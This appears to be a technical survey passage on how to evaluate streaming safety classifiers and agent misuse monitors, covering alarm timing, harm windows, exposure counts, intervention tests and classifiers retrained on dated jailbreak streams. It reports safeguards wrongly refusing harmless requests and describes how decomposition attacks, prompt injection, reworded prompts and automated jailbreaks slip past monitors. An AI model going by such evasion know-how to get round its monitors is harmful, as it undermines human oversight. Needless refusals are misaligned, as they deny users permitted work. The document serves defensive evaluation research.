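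| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | FPR on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard 1B | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| StreamGuard 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

Qwen3Guard-Stream is in its strict setting throughout. StreamGuard raises more alarms on time at every size because it misses fewer responses, not because it is quicker. For each of the six classifiers, 97% to 98% of the responses it flagged were flagged on time. At 8B, StreamGuard's lead is 2.7 points, or about 22 of the 813 responses, and the two classifiers have nearly the same FPR on XSTest. At the middle size, StreamGuard's higher FPR may account for part of its lead.

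The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these responses, so the test hardly shows whether a classifier can wait through a safe opening. It also has no category for alarms that come too early, so a classifier that flagged every response at its second token would count as on time in practically every case. The paper's F1 on this set doesn't correct for this, because the set contains no harmless responses and precision is therefore always 100%. F1 then equals 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall, so StreamGuard's F1 of 97.5% follows directly from its recall of 95.1%.

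The choice of training target involves a trade-off between early alarms and false ones. When the researchers replaced the average score of the continuations with the score of the worst one, the classifier flagged 95.1% of the harmful responses on time, and its FPR on XSTest rose to 6.8%. With the score of the mildest continuation, the figures were 82.5% and 4.1%. The results also varied with the model that wrote the continuations. Targets from Llama 3 8B alone led to 93.8% on time and an FPR of 5.2%, and targets from Qwen2.5 7B alone led to 85.9% and 4.4%. A forecast therefore depends partly on how the models that write the continuations behave, and a service whose own model behaves differently may need new targets.

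The 300 responses with human labels do show early alarms. *NExT-Guard* recorded where each classifier first fired, as a fraction of the response's length, and compared the distribution of these positions with that of the onsets the annotators had marked. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor, both trained on token labels, fired near the start of the response far more often than the annotators found harm there. The paper's own classifier, also called NExT-Guard, was not trained on token labels. It takes an existing offline classifier, selects the internal features that differ most between harmful and harmless examples (typically 32), and adds up their weighted activations at each token. The positions of its first alarms closely followed the distribution of the onsets.

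The researchers conclude that training on token labels makes classifiers react to single keywords. Different definitions of onset could explain part of the result. The annotators marked explicitly harmful content, whereas FineHarm labels even an ordinary noun as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence. A monitor that has learned FineHarm's labels well should therefore fire before the point the annotators marked.

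Matching distributions also don't prove that the individual alarms were well timed. Suppose one response turns harmful a fifth of the way through and another four fifths of the way through. If a classifier fires at four fifths in the first and at one fifth in the second, its alarms have the same distribution as the onsets of harm, but one is late and the other is early. A better test would subtract the onset from the alarm position in each response and report the differences.

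### A window for agents

An AI agent can do a lot of harmless work before it does anything harmful, and it may take several harmful steps before it reaches the attacker's goal. A single onset is a poor description of such a run. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, therefore use three points, all of them in the agent's own messages:

- Evidence onset (E) is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful.
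- Goal onset (O) is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal.
- Execution (X) is the first tool call at or after the goal onset, when the agent carries the goal out. If no tool call follows, X equals O.

The harm window runs from E to X. An alarm before E is early and an alarm after X is late.

In their main example, the agent drafts an email meant to trick people into giving up their passwords (message 14) and commits to sending it (message 25). It receives passwords and logs in with them. It then commits to mailing the stolen data to the attacker (message 67, the goal onset) and mails it (message 68, the execution). Pramod and his colleagues also want to credit an alarm at message 25, so the window has to be open by then. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and an alarm at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

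Recall then splits into three shares of the harmful runs:

recall = ρ(early) + ρ(timed) + ρ(late).

The running maximum M from the arithmetic of repeated checks determines whether an alarm is early, timed or late. With a threshold η, an alarm is early if M reaches η before message E, timed if M first reaches η between E and X, and late if M first reaches η after X. Lowering the threshold can't delay the first alarm, so recall can't fall. The timed share can fall, however, because some alarms that came between E and X may now come before E. The best threshold for recall may therefore be a bad one for timing.

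Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool result. The benchmark has about 6,200 runs, including harmless controls. The table shows four monitors that use the language model Gemma 4, each with a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 10% on harmless runs.

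| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition, recall | Decomposition, in window | Injection, recall | Injection, in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole run so far, judging every message | 95.6% | 16.6% | none | none |
| The whole run so far, judging only the agent's action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Suspicious passages that a first model has quoted | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

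Most of the configurations flagged 78% to 96% of the decomposition attacks, but the first alarm fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of the attacks. The ranking by timing also differs from the ranking by recall. The monitor that judges every message has the highest recall in the table and the worst timing. It has no figures for injection attacks because no threshold brought its false positive rate below 63%.

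The reported timing figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data itself, and did so separately for recall and for timing. When they set the thresholds on separate calibration data, the share of decomposition attacks with an alarm in the window fell by about 12 points on average for the Gemma monitors.

Nearly all the loss on decomposition attacks came from early alarms. If the messages before E looked like those in a harmless run, a monitor with an FPR of 10% should flag no more than about 10% of harmful runs before E. The monitors flagged far more, so they must have picked up something in those messages. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alarms and found some harmful content before the alarm in 20 of them, often in preparatory steps. The monitor that judges every message mostly fired at the user's message just before E. After an adjustment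 for this, its timing was about as good as that of the monitor that judges only actions.

The position of E is also uncertain. A language model placed it, and when a second model labeled 40 of the runs, the two chose the same message in 67.5% of them. Allowing alarms up to four messages before E raised the timed share by 14 to 27 points for the five monitors in that comparison and left their order unchanged. Even with a gain of 27 points, the best monitor in the table would reach only about 77%, well below its 93% recall.

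All the runs are synthetic. A single model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools, and no attacker tried to adapt to the monitors. Even so, the gap between recall and timing is large enough that recall alone can't show that a monitor intervenes at the right moment.

### When an early alarm is a success

DreamGuard (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Its main timing measure is the share of unsafe runs in which the first intervention comes strictly before the first hazardous step. An alarm at message 1 of the phishing run would count as a success by this measure but a failure by the harm window.

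On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by an average of 3.63 steps. It also flagged 3.7% of safe runs. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, in which one run would change either rate by almost four percentage points.

This measure does not penalize firing too soon, so in one of the paper's ablations, a version with too many false alarms to be useful scored higher than the full system. On ASSE-Security, another agent benchmark, the full system intervened ahead of the hazard in 34.8% of unsafe runs and flagged 9.8% of safe ones. A version that had skipped the first stage of training intervened ahead of the hazard in 63.0% of unsafe runs but flagged 92.0% of safe ones.

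The measure is also too strict about late alarms. DreamGuard decides before the agent acts, so an alarm at the hazardous step itself still prevents the harm, but Lin and colleagues don't count it as a success. The harm window does count an alarm at message X, but that message already contains the tool call when the monitor reads it. The alarm can therefore prevent harm only if the service holds the call back until the monitor has returned its decision.

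The value of an early alarm depends on what would have happened without it. As a control, Pramod and colleagues cut each of 548 harmful runs at three points, after which the agent refuses. In the versions where it refuses at the evidence onset, it never does anything harmful. With most of the language models tested, the monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs, at thresholds meant for a 10% false positive rate. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent behaved well. An operator looking for malicious users might still want them, since the user did ask for something harmful, but they don't help an operator who only wants to stop harmful actions, because the agent had already refused.

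### Labels that use the ending

Several of these methods use the future when they create labels or training targets. DreamGuard's training needs to know when the first hazardous step, h, will come. For the steps shortly before it, up to a fixed horizon, the target risk at step t is

exp(−(h − t − 1)/ρ),

where ρ sets how quickly the target fades with distance. With ρ = 2, the three steps before the hazard have targets of 0.37, 0.61 and 1, in that order. DreamGuard couldn't calculate h during a live run, but it doesn't have to. It has learned to recognize the kinds of steps that came before a hazard in the training data, and at test time it reads only the past. The use of h in training is legitimate for the same reason that a weather service may train on what the weather did next.

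The same applies to the simplest hindsight label, which gives every prefix the label of the finished response. Suppose a certain prefix occurs many times in the training data and a share q of those responses end in harm. If the classifier gives the prefix a score of p, its average loss under the usual training rule (cross-entropy) is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. In principle, then, the hindsight label also teaches the classifier to forecast. The trouble comes from the mix of training responses. If "Sure, here is an overview" opens 60 harmful and 40 harmless responses, the best score for it is 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 flags it every time. In live traffic the same opening might lead to harm once in a thousand cases, and the right forecast would be 0.001. Sampled continuations reduce the noise, because each prefix gets 16 endings instead of one, but their forecasts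 are also wrong for live traffic if the prompts or the continuations are unrealistic.

What a test score means depends on whether the labels use information from later in the stream. In *S-MARC*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that follows spoken conversations and decides every second whether, for instance, a speaker is interrupting or just signaling attention. They built a 120-hour dataset, half real and half synthetic, with a label for each second. The annotator had access only to the current second and what came before it. A system that listens live could therefore in principle match every label, so each mismatch is either an error by the system or a mistake in the label.

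An annotator who followed this rule would call the burglar's early question about the neighbors' holiday harmless. A classifier that let the question through would then count as correct, even though the answer helped the burglar.

Testers can use both labels on the same data. Suppose annotators with hindsight find 100 harmful messages, and annotators who see only the past recognize 60 of them. A classifier flags 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40. Its recall is 54% against the hindsight labels and 90% against the past-only labels. The first figure shows that 46 harmful messages get through. The second shows that a better classifier of the same kind could catch at most six of them without guessing. To catch the other 40, the service would have to wait for more context or accept more false alarms.

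## Tests in which the classifier stops or delays the output

A service can hold text back until the classifier has seen more context, cut a response off, have the model rewrite a passage, or make an agent choose a different action. A replay does none of this, because the stored text continues after every alarm. An intervention test connects the classifier to a running model and carries out the classifier's decisions.

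If the service only delays the text, the model still writes the same tokens, so a replay gives the right verdicts and the tester only has to add the release times. If the service stops the response, everything before the stop is the same as in the stored version. But if the run continues after the classifier acts, the tester can't use the stored continuation. Suppose a recorded agent sends an email containing a customer's home address and then closes the ticket, and the classifier would have blocked the email. The agent might then have removed the address and sent the email, which is a success, found another way to send the address, which is a failure, or given up, which leaves the task unfinished. The replay shows the same block in all three cases.

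### A harmful sentence at tokens 120 to 150

Suppose a 600-token response contains one harmful sentence, from token 120 to token 150. The model writes 50 tokens a second, each check takes 0.2 seconds, and the classifier recognizes the sentence as harmful only after reading all of it. These numbers are invented, but the settings in the table are real.

NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language models, can check a response in chunks. The example configuration in NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* uses 200-token chunks and carries 50 tokens over from one chunk to the next as context. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, the stream_first setting determines whether users get the tokens before or after the check. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a similar choice, except that the safer option holds back the whole response.

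| Setting | First text appears after | Harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo, check each chunk before release | 4.2 seconds | 0 |
| NeMo, stream first | almost at once | 31 |
| OpenAI, hold until all checks finish | 12.2 seconds | 0 |
| OpenAI, stream while checks run | almost at once | 31 |

Whether NeMo holds the chunk or streams it first, the classifier reads the same 200 tokens and raises the same alarm after 4.2 seconds, so a replay would give both settings the same recall. When the service holds the chunk, the classifier may use tokens 151 to 200 to judge the sentence, because none of the text has left the server. When the service streams first, the user finishes receiving the sentence 1.2 seconds before the alarm. The alarm can still stop the rest of the response, but a tester can't count the sentence as prevented.

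Holding chunks doesn't always prevent exposure either. With chunks of 128 tokens, the first check would cover only the first nine tokens of the harmful sentence. The classifier would pass the chunk, and the service would release those nine tokens before the second check caught the sentence. If a 31-token sentence can start anywhere, it crosses a chunk boundary in 15% of cases with chunks of 200 tokens and in 23% with chunks of 128. The smaller chunks increase this risk but cut the wait for the first text from 4.2 to about 2.8 seconds.

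By default, OpenAI's library holds the whole response until it has been checked, and AWS holds each chunk. NeMo's default, once the operator has turned on streaming for output checks, is to send text before checking it. NVIDIA claims in its post that chunk-by-chunk validation keeps partial outputs from exposing unsafe content, but the example configuration there sends text first, and NVIDIA warns that in this mode objectionable text may already have reached the user. A test report that names only the toolkit therefore omits the most important setting, which is whether text is held until it has been checked.

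### A second check that can overrule the first

FreoStream uses a slower second check to cancel false alarms. This check starts when the first one raises an alarm, and it works from a predicted continuation of the response rather than the real one. The service blocks the response only if both checks judge it unsafe.

The guarded model keeps writing while the second check runs. The check can produce up to 1,024 tokens before deciding, and Wang and colleagues don't count the text a user would receive during that time. If the check took two seconds and the model wrote 50 tokens a second, the user would receive another 100 tokens after a correct alarm. An operator could prevent this by holding the text from the first alarm until the check finished, but a false alarm would then delay the output by two seconds.

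To test FreoStream, Wang and colleagues collected complete responses from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to jailbreaks and to harmless questions on sensitive subjects. They removed responses in which the models themselves had refused. GPT-5 then judged whether each attack had succeeded and whether each harmless question had been refused. The table shows averages over four sets of attacks and four sets of harmless questions.

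| Guarded model | Second check | Successful attacks | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | off | 12.03% | 28.71% |
| GPT-4o | on | 12.51% | 7.20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | off | 6.46% | 20.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | on | 6.35% | 9.37% |

The second check removed three quarters of the wrong refusals for GPT-4o and more than half for DeepSeek-R1, with almost no increase in missed attacks. The whole increase for GPT-4o comes from one set of attacks, where 43 of 157 succeeded instead of 40. A check that only cancels alarms can't stop additional attacks, so the slight decrease for DeepSeek-R1 must have another cause. It may come from variation in GPT-5's judgments, so differences this small are weak evidence.

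These figures also don't measure when the classifier blocked the response. For the streaming classifiers that Wang and colleagues used as baselines, a response counts as guarded once an alarm ends it, even if most of the harmful text came before the alarm.

### Counting the harmful frames a viewer sees

Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, replaced the attack success rate with exposure, the amount of harmful material released before the classifier acts. They studied a model that generates video in short chunks and shows each chunk as soon as it is ready. If chunk t contains hₜ harmful frames and the service stops at chunk τ without showing it, then

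exposure = h₁ + h₂ + … + h_(τ−1).

Each video lasts about five seconds and has 81 frames in seven chunks. The test used 374 unsafe prompts and 225 harmless ones. As in FreoStream, a first check that takes little compute determines when to run a better one. A small network reads the generator's internal state before a chunk becomes visible. If the network's score crosses a threshold, the service holds the chunk while a video language model checks the frames, and stops the video only if that model confirms the harm.

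The checking budget is the average number of frames that the more compute-intensive detector examines in a harmless video. Cao and colleagues set each threshold on one half of the data and measured the results on the other.

| Defense | Harmful frames shown (95% interval) | Unsafe prompts with none shown | Harmless videos stopped | Frames checked per harmless video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 (42.81–49.59) | 21.9% | 0% | 0 |
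| Image classifier, 16 frames a second | 9.36 (7.53–11.40) | 74.3% | 1.3% | 80.3 |
| Cheap check alone | 6.61 (5.17–8.23) | 71.1% | 4.4% | 0 |
| Cheap check, then video model | 2.35 (1.67–3.11) | 81.0% | 0.4% | 5.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 (0.46–1.42) | 89.6% | 1.8% | 80.1 |

The combination requires about a fifteenth as much checking as running the video model on every chunk, and lets through 1.44 more harmful frames on average. When the video model checked randomly chosen chunks with a similar amount of checking, viewers saw 37.20 harmful frames, so the benefit comes from choosing the right chunks. The difference in wrongly stopped videos between the last two rows means little because the counts are only one and four.

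Defenses can also rank differently by exposure than by number of successes. The image classifier kept slightly more videos entirely free of harmful frames than the lightweight check alone, but it let through more frames when it failed. Its exposure of 9.36 frames assumes that the service releases each chunk before checking it. If the service holds each chunk until the check is complete, exposure falls to 7.27 frames.

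The combined system added little delay. One call to the video model takes about 0.32 seconds, and a harmless video triggers 0.44 calls on average, which adds 0.14 seconds to the whole video. By comparison, the generator takes 1.87 seconds per chunk.

The video model is also one of five detectors that define which frames are harmful, so these automatic labels favor the defenses that use it. Cao and colleagues therefore had people judge every chunk of 70 videos. By the human labels, viewers saw 48.6 frames after the onset of harm with no defense, 39.1 with random checks, 3.1 with the combined system and 1.2 with the video model run on every chunk, so the ranking doesn't depend on the automatic labels.

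These results depend on the prompts. A filter that read only the prompt blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe requests and reduced exposure to zero, because the requests openly named the harm. When the filter's own model reworded the blocked requests, 154 got through. On those 154, the filter was no better than no defense (14.93 frames), while the combined system reduced exposure to 2.59 frames (1.10–4.40). The combined system did worse when the request changed halfway through the video. Exposure was 10.93 frames with no defense, 6.63 (4.81–8.61) with the combined system, and 1.48 when the video model ran on every chunk. The low-compute check often missed the change, apparently because the generator's internal state still reflected the harmless opening.

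### After the alarm

Cao and colleagues calculated most of these results, including those for every stopping rule, from a single set of recordings. This works because they fixed the random numbers for each video, so a stopped video is identical to the beginning of the undefended one. As a check, they actually ran three of the rules and got the same exposure, down to the last frame. The match requires the same type of graphics card, because tiny rounding differences grow as the model builds on its own output.

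Repairing the video instead of stopping it could not be tested on a recording, because the system had to generate new video. After an alarm, it went back one chunk and generated it again, pushing the model's internal state away from the direction associated with harm. The lightweight check's average score on the new chunks fell from 9.26 to −5.21, and in 88% of 359 interventions the score dropped below the alarm threshold. But viewers still saw 40.74 harmful frames, compared with 46.25 when the system did nothing. The push had changed the state that the check measures without removing the harm from the video. Evaluators therefore have to judge a real intervention by something other than the score that triggered it.

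A user whose video is stopped can also try again. When an attacker could submit each unsafe prompt up to four times, total exposure under the combined system rose from 2.53 to 8.28 frames. With the low-compute check alone, it reached 25.27 frames. Single-attempt tests therefore understate the exposure of a user who keeps trying.

### Blocking an agent's next action

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the same kind of safeguard on recorded runs and on running agents. Before an agent takes an action, a language model predicts its consequences and whether it would break a safety rule. In the strictest setting, a predicted violation blocks the action. The agent receives an explanation and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

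On recorded runs, the predictors had to judge the current action or one up to five steps later. Most actions are harmless, so the predictors often had high accuracy while missing many violations. Several missed more violations at the later steps. The researchers didn't calculate whether the predictors that did better on recordings also made running agents safer. The scores for later steps are also hard to apply to a live agent, because the labels come from what the agent did next in the recording, and an agent that is blocked now may never take those steps.

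The next table shows what happened when the safeguard blocked actions on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office and other digital tasks. The safety score measures how well the agent stayed within its permissions. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, with blocking | Task completion, no prediction | Task completion, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
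| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Safety improved for all four agents, but the results have no confidence intervals. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points may be mostly chance, because the Qwen agent's safety score without prediction varied between 76.8 and 78.8 across three sets of runs. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that finished the task safely rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents. Blocking also multiplied tokens per task by about six on HarnessAudit and about three on the household tasks. When the prediction was only advice that the agent could request, safety scores on HarnessAudit changed by −3.4 to +2.6 points.

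Zhao and colleagues then altered the feedback to the Qwen agent to find out how much the quality of the prediction mattered.

| Feedback before each action | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal risk judgment, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |
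| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Trying the action in a copy made the agent no safer than the normal prediction did, even though a trial shows what the action does and so should be more accurate than any prediction for that step. This is the study's best evidence that accuracy on single steps doesn't carry over to whole runs.

When the agent received the unrelated explanation, the safeguard kept its original risk judgment and could still block the same kinds of action. The agent lost only the information it needed to correct itself, which would explain why it completed fewer tasks. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the researchers' interpretation that agents don't make proper use of the content of predictions.

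When the prediction was reversed, the safeguard let through what was predicted to be dangerous and blocked what was predicted to be safe. This version got the highest safety score of all, so anyone who saw only that score would choose it. The agent probably broke few rules because it could hardly do anything.

### Exposure, delay and broken tasks

An intervention test should therefore report three figures besides recall and the false-positive rate.

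Exposure is the amount of harmful text, video or action that gets through, averaged over all harmful runs, including those where none gets through. The tester has to state what counts toward exposure. Cao and colleagues counted only frames labeled harmful; counting every frame after the onset would have raised undefended exposure by about 16%. If users can retry, exposure should cover all their attempts.

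The delay to first output measures how long a buffer makes users wait before a response starts. It should be measured on harmless requests, which make up nearly all traffic, using the same model with and without the classifier. If a system like FreoStream held text during its second check, tests should also report the longest pause, because the delays would come in the middle of a response.

The number of harmless tasks the classifier breaks is harder to measure. A false alarm may do no damage if the agent finds another way to finish, or it may ruin an hour of work. Agents also fail by chance, so if the tester runs each harmless task once without the classifier and once with it, the tasks that only the first run completes may include some that the classifier didn't break. If an agent completes every task with a probability of 84%, independently in each run, then about 13% of tasks (0.84 ×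 0.16) will succeed in the first run and fail in the second even if the classifier never fires. The tester needs another set of runs without the classifier to measure this share, and should blame the classifier only for the failures beyond it.

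## Requests in date order and classifiers that keep learning

An intervention test follows one response or one agent run, but a service receives requests for months, and in that time attackers change their methods and operators retrain their classifiers. To test a classifier over such a period, a tester replays dated requests in their original order. If the classifier learns during the replay, its verdict on a request depends on what it has learned by then, so the tester must also control when each request and each label becomes available for training.

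### Predict, score, then learn

The usual procedure is prequential evaluation, also called test-then-train. The tester runs the classifier on each request and scores its decision before the classifier may learn from that request. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes the same procedure in blocks, which suits weekly retraining. The tester trains the classifier on the first week, tests it on the second, then adds the second week to the training data and retrains the classifier before testing it on the third.

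The simplest score is the running error, which *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) defines as the average loss since the start of the stream:

L_T = (1/T) × Σ ℓ(yₜ, ŷₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Here yₜ is the true label of request t, ŷₜ is the verdict, and ℓ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Early mistakes stay in this average permanently. A classifier that gets 100 of its first 1,000 requests wrong and 10 of every later 1,000 has a running error of 1.9% after 10,000 requests, although its current error rate is 1%. This helps explain why prequential scores are more pessimistic than scores from a separate test set, as *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) notes.

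A sliding window drops old mistakes by averaging over the last w requests only:

W_T = (1/w) × Σ ℓ(yₜ, ŷₜ), summed over t = T − w + 1, …, T.

A fading factor f gradually reduces the weight of older mistakes, so a mistake from k requests ago has weight fᵏ. *Dynamic Ensemble Size Adjustment for Memory Constrained Mondrian Forest* (2022) uses f = 0.995, which halves a mistake's weight after about 138 requests.

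A short window reacts sooner when attacks change, but it works poorly when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, about 90% of 1,000-request windows will contain none, so recall can't be calculated for them. Overall error doesn't help either, because a classifier that allowed everything would have an error of only 0.01%. Testers should therefore track recall and the false positive rate separately, over windows long enough to contain harmful requests.

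### Six requests and a late label

Labels often arrive long after the verdict, for instance when a reviewer has a backlog. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) models this with a queue, where each item waits until its label arrives. The tester then scores the prediction the model made when the item came in. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) also describes scoring the revised predictions a model makes before the label arrives. A revised verdict can't undo an answer that has already been sent, but it may help an operator decide whether to suspend an account.

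In the following invented example, the classifier blocks only requests that use a trick a reviewer has already confirmed as harmful. The reviewer's label for each request arrives just after the classifier's verdict on the next one. In the last column, the tester releases each label one step early, before that verdict.

| Request | Label | Verdict, labels on time | Verdict, labels one step early |
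|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Role-play trick | harmful | allow | allow |
| 2. Role-play trick | harmful | allow | block |
| 3. Soup recipe | harmless | allow | allow |
| 4. Coded message | harmful | allow | allow |
| 5. Coded message | harmful | allow | block |
| 6. Coded message | harmful | block | block |

With labels on time, the running error is four in six and recall is one in five. With early labels, the error is two in six and recall is three in five. Over the last three requests, the error is two in three with labels on time and one in three with early labels. The early column still follows the test-then-train rule, since the classifier judges each request before learning from it. The rule is therefore not enough when labels are late, and the tester also has to replay the labels' arrival times.

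The order of the requests matters just as much. If requests 2 and 4 trade places, the labels for both tricks arrive before either trick appears again, and the error falls from four in six to two in six. Attackers who have just learned a new trick tend to use it in bursts, and shuffling spreads those requests apart. A shuffled stream may therefore make a classifier with late labels look more accurate than it would be in real use.

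### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of a safety classifier on requests in date order. Its stream contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. It studies universal jailbreaks, which are templates where a user can insert any harmful question.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted templates and voted on them. The researchers recovered the votes from 188 archived snapshots of the site and kept 76 distinct templates. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. On average, half the draws imitated novices, who choose a template in proportion to its total votes, and half imitated experts, who follow the templates gaining votes fastest. Another 900 jailbreaks came from dated posts on forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers relabeled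 these posts because the original labels were poor. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a dated log of real conversations with a chatbot. The researchers found and relabeled 54 jailbreaks among them.

The researchers trained a classifier on the first month of requests, with human labels, and then retrained it every week by self-training. The classifier judged each new request, and at the end of the week they added that week's requests to the training data with the classifier's own verdicts as labels. The retrained classifier then judged the following week's requests. For comparison, they also ran a version with human labels for every past request and one that they never updated.

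| Classifier | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier without updates missed 42 of every 1,000 jailbreaks, and the self-trained one missed three. In the last month, the first classifier's recall had fallen to 94.5%, while the self-trained classifier's recall stayed at 99.7%, even with only monthly retraining.

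The learning in this test was causal, because each week's classifier was trained only on earlier weeks. However, the researchers used hindsight to build the stream. Each JailbreakChat template first appears on the day its popularity peaked, which nobody could have recognized as the peak at the time. The researchers also estimated votes between two snapshots by drawing a straight line, which requires the later snapshot. The classifier wasn't given this later information, but the stream is still a reconstruction rather than a record of the requests a service received.

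The threshold is a more serious concern. Piet and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1% but describe no rule for choosing the threshold in advance, so they probably set it using scores from the test stream. An operator in 2023 would have had to set it using data from earlier weeks and might have missed the 0.1% target. That target also corresponds to fewer than 20 false alarms in the whole dataset.

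The self-trained classifier's 99.7% has a narrow confidence interval of ±0.06 points, but that interval comes from ten repetitions with different random seeds and doesn't account for the choice of jailbreak templates. The roughly 3,000 jailbreaks from the website use at most 76 templates, each combined with many harmful questions, so other templates could give a quite different result.

### When a classifier's own labels are wrong

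Self-training works only if most of the labels the classifier gives itself are correct. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained classifier couldn't reach an FPR of 0.1%. At an FPR of 1%, its recall was 97.5%, no better than the 98.0% without updates, while retraining with human labels still gave 99.8%. A missed jailbreak enters the training data as harmless, so a weak first classifier can pass its mistakes on to the next one.

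Recall at 1% FPR also fell, from 99.8% to 97.8%, when the researchers had a full month of human labels but retrained the classifier only on the half of the data it was least certain about. They ran each of these variants once, so differences of half a point mean little.

Self-training probably benefited from the high share of harmful requests in the stream, where about one in six was a jailbreak. With a recall of 99.7% and an FPR of 0.1%, a classifier would correctly label about 3,890 jailbreaks as harmful and mislabel about 20 harmless requests, roughly 200 correct "harmful" labels for each wrong one. In a million requests with 100 harmful ones, the same rates would give about 100 correct "harmful" labels and 1,000 wrong ones. A classifier that trained on those labels would learn mostly from its own false alarms. The experiment doesn't show whether self-training would still work at such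 a low rate of harm.

### What data from 2023 can still show

The data show that a classifier can lose several points of recall within months if nobody updates it, and that regular retraining can prevent this if attacks change slowly. Comparing update schedules on the same stream remains useful even after the attacks in it are out of date.

The study covers single messages with human-written, reusable jailbreaks and assumes attackers don't know about the classifier, so the 99.7% is not an estimate for current attacks. The researchers also tried two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, which search for text that gets past a model's safety training. The self-trained classifier caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts, because neither resembled anything in its training data.

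A separate monitor caught 40% and 59% of them. It takes requests that have already produced a harmful response, isolates the suspected jailbreak, combines it with ten other harmful questions and checks how many kinds of harm the answers contain. The monitor can find new attacks for the next round of training, but it runs too late to stop the original response.

### A memory that learns during the test

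*Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that adapts without retraining. The system keeps a memory of short entries. Each entry states when to block a kind of attack and when to allow similar harmless requests. A language model reads the relevant entries before deciding whether to block a new request.

The paper's main results use a frozen memory. In a further experiment, the researchers left one of six attack methods out of the memory and sent the system a stream of requests, half using that attack and half harmless. The system judged each request before learning from it. A reviewer model then assessed each interaction without access to the benchmark's labels. The researchers ran 15 random orders of 640 requests on HarmBench, a set of harmful chat requests, and eight orders of 352 on AgentHarm, a set of tasks for AI agents. The table shows the AgentHarm results, with the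 learning system's figures taken from the end of the stream.

| Attack method left out | Harmful tasks allowed, frozen | Harmful tasks allowed, learning | Harmless tasks refused, frozen | Harmless tasks refused, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 42.0% | 23.2% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| PAP | 73.9% | 34.5% | 5.1% | 17.0% |
| TAP | 27.8% | 14.3% | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| ReNeLLM | 31.2% | 1.8% | 7.4% | 13.0% |
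| FlipAttack | 33.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 53.4% | 39.9% | 4.5% | 9.4% |

On average, learning cut the share of harmful tasks that got through from 44% to 20% and raised the share of harmless tasks refused from 6% to 14%. On HarmBench, the share of harmless requests refused was much smaller, at 3.6% to 5.4% at the end of the stream.

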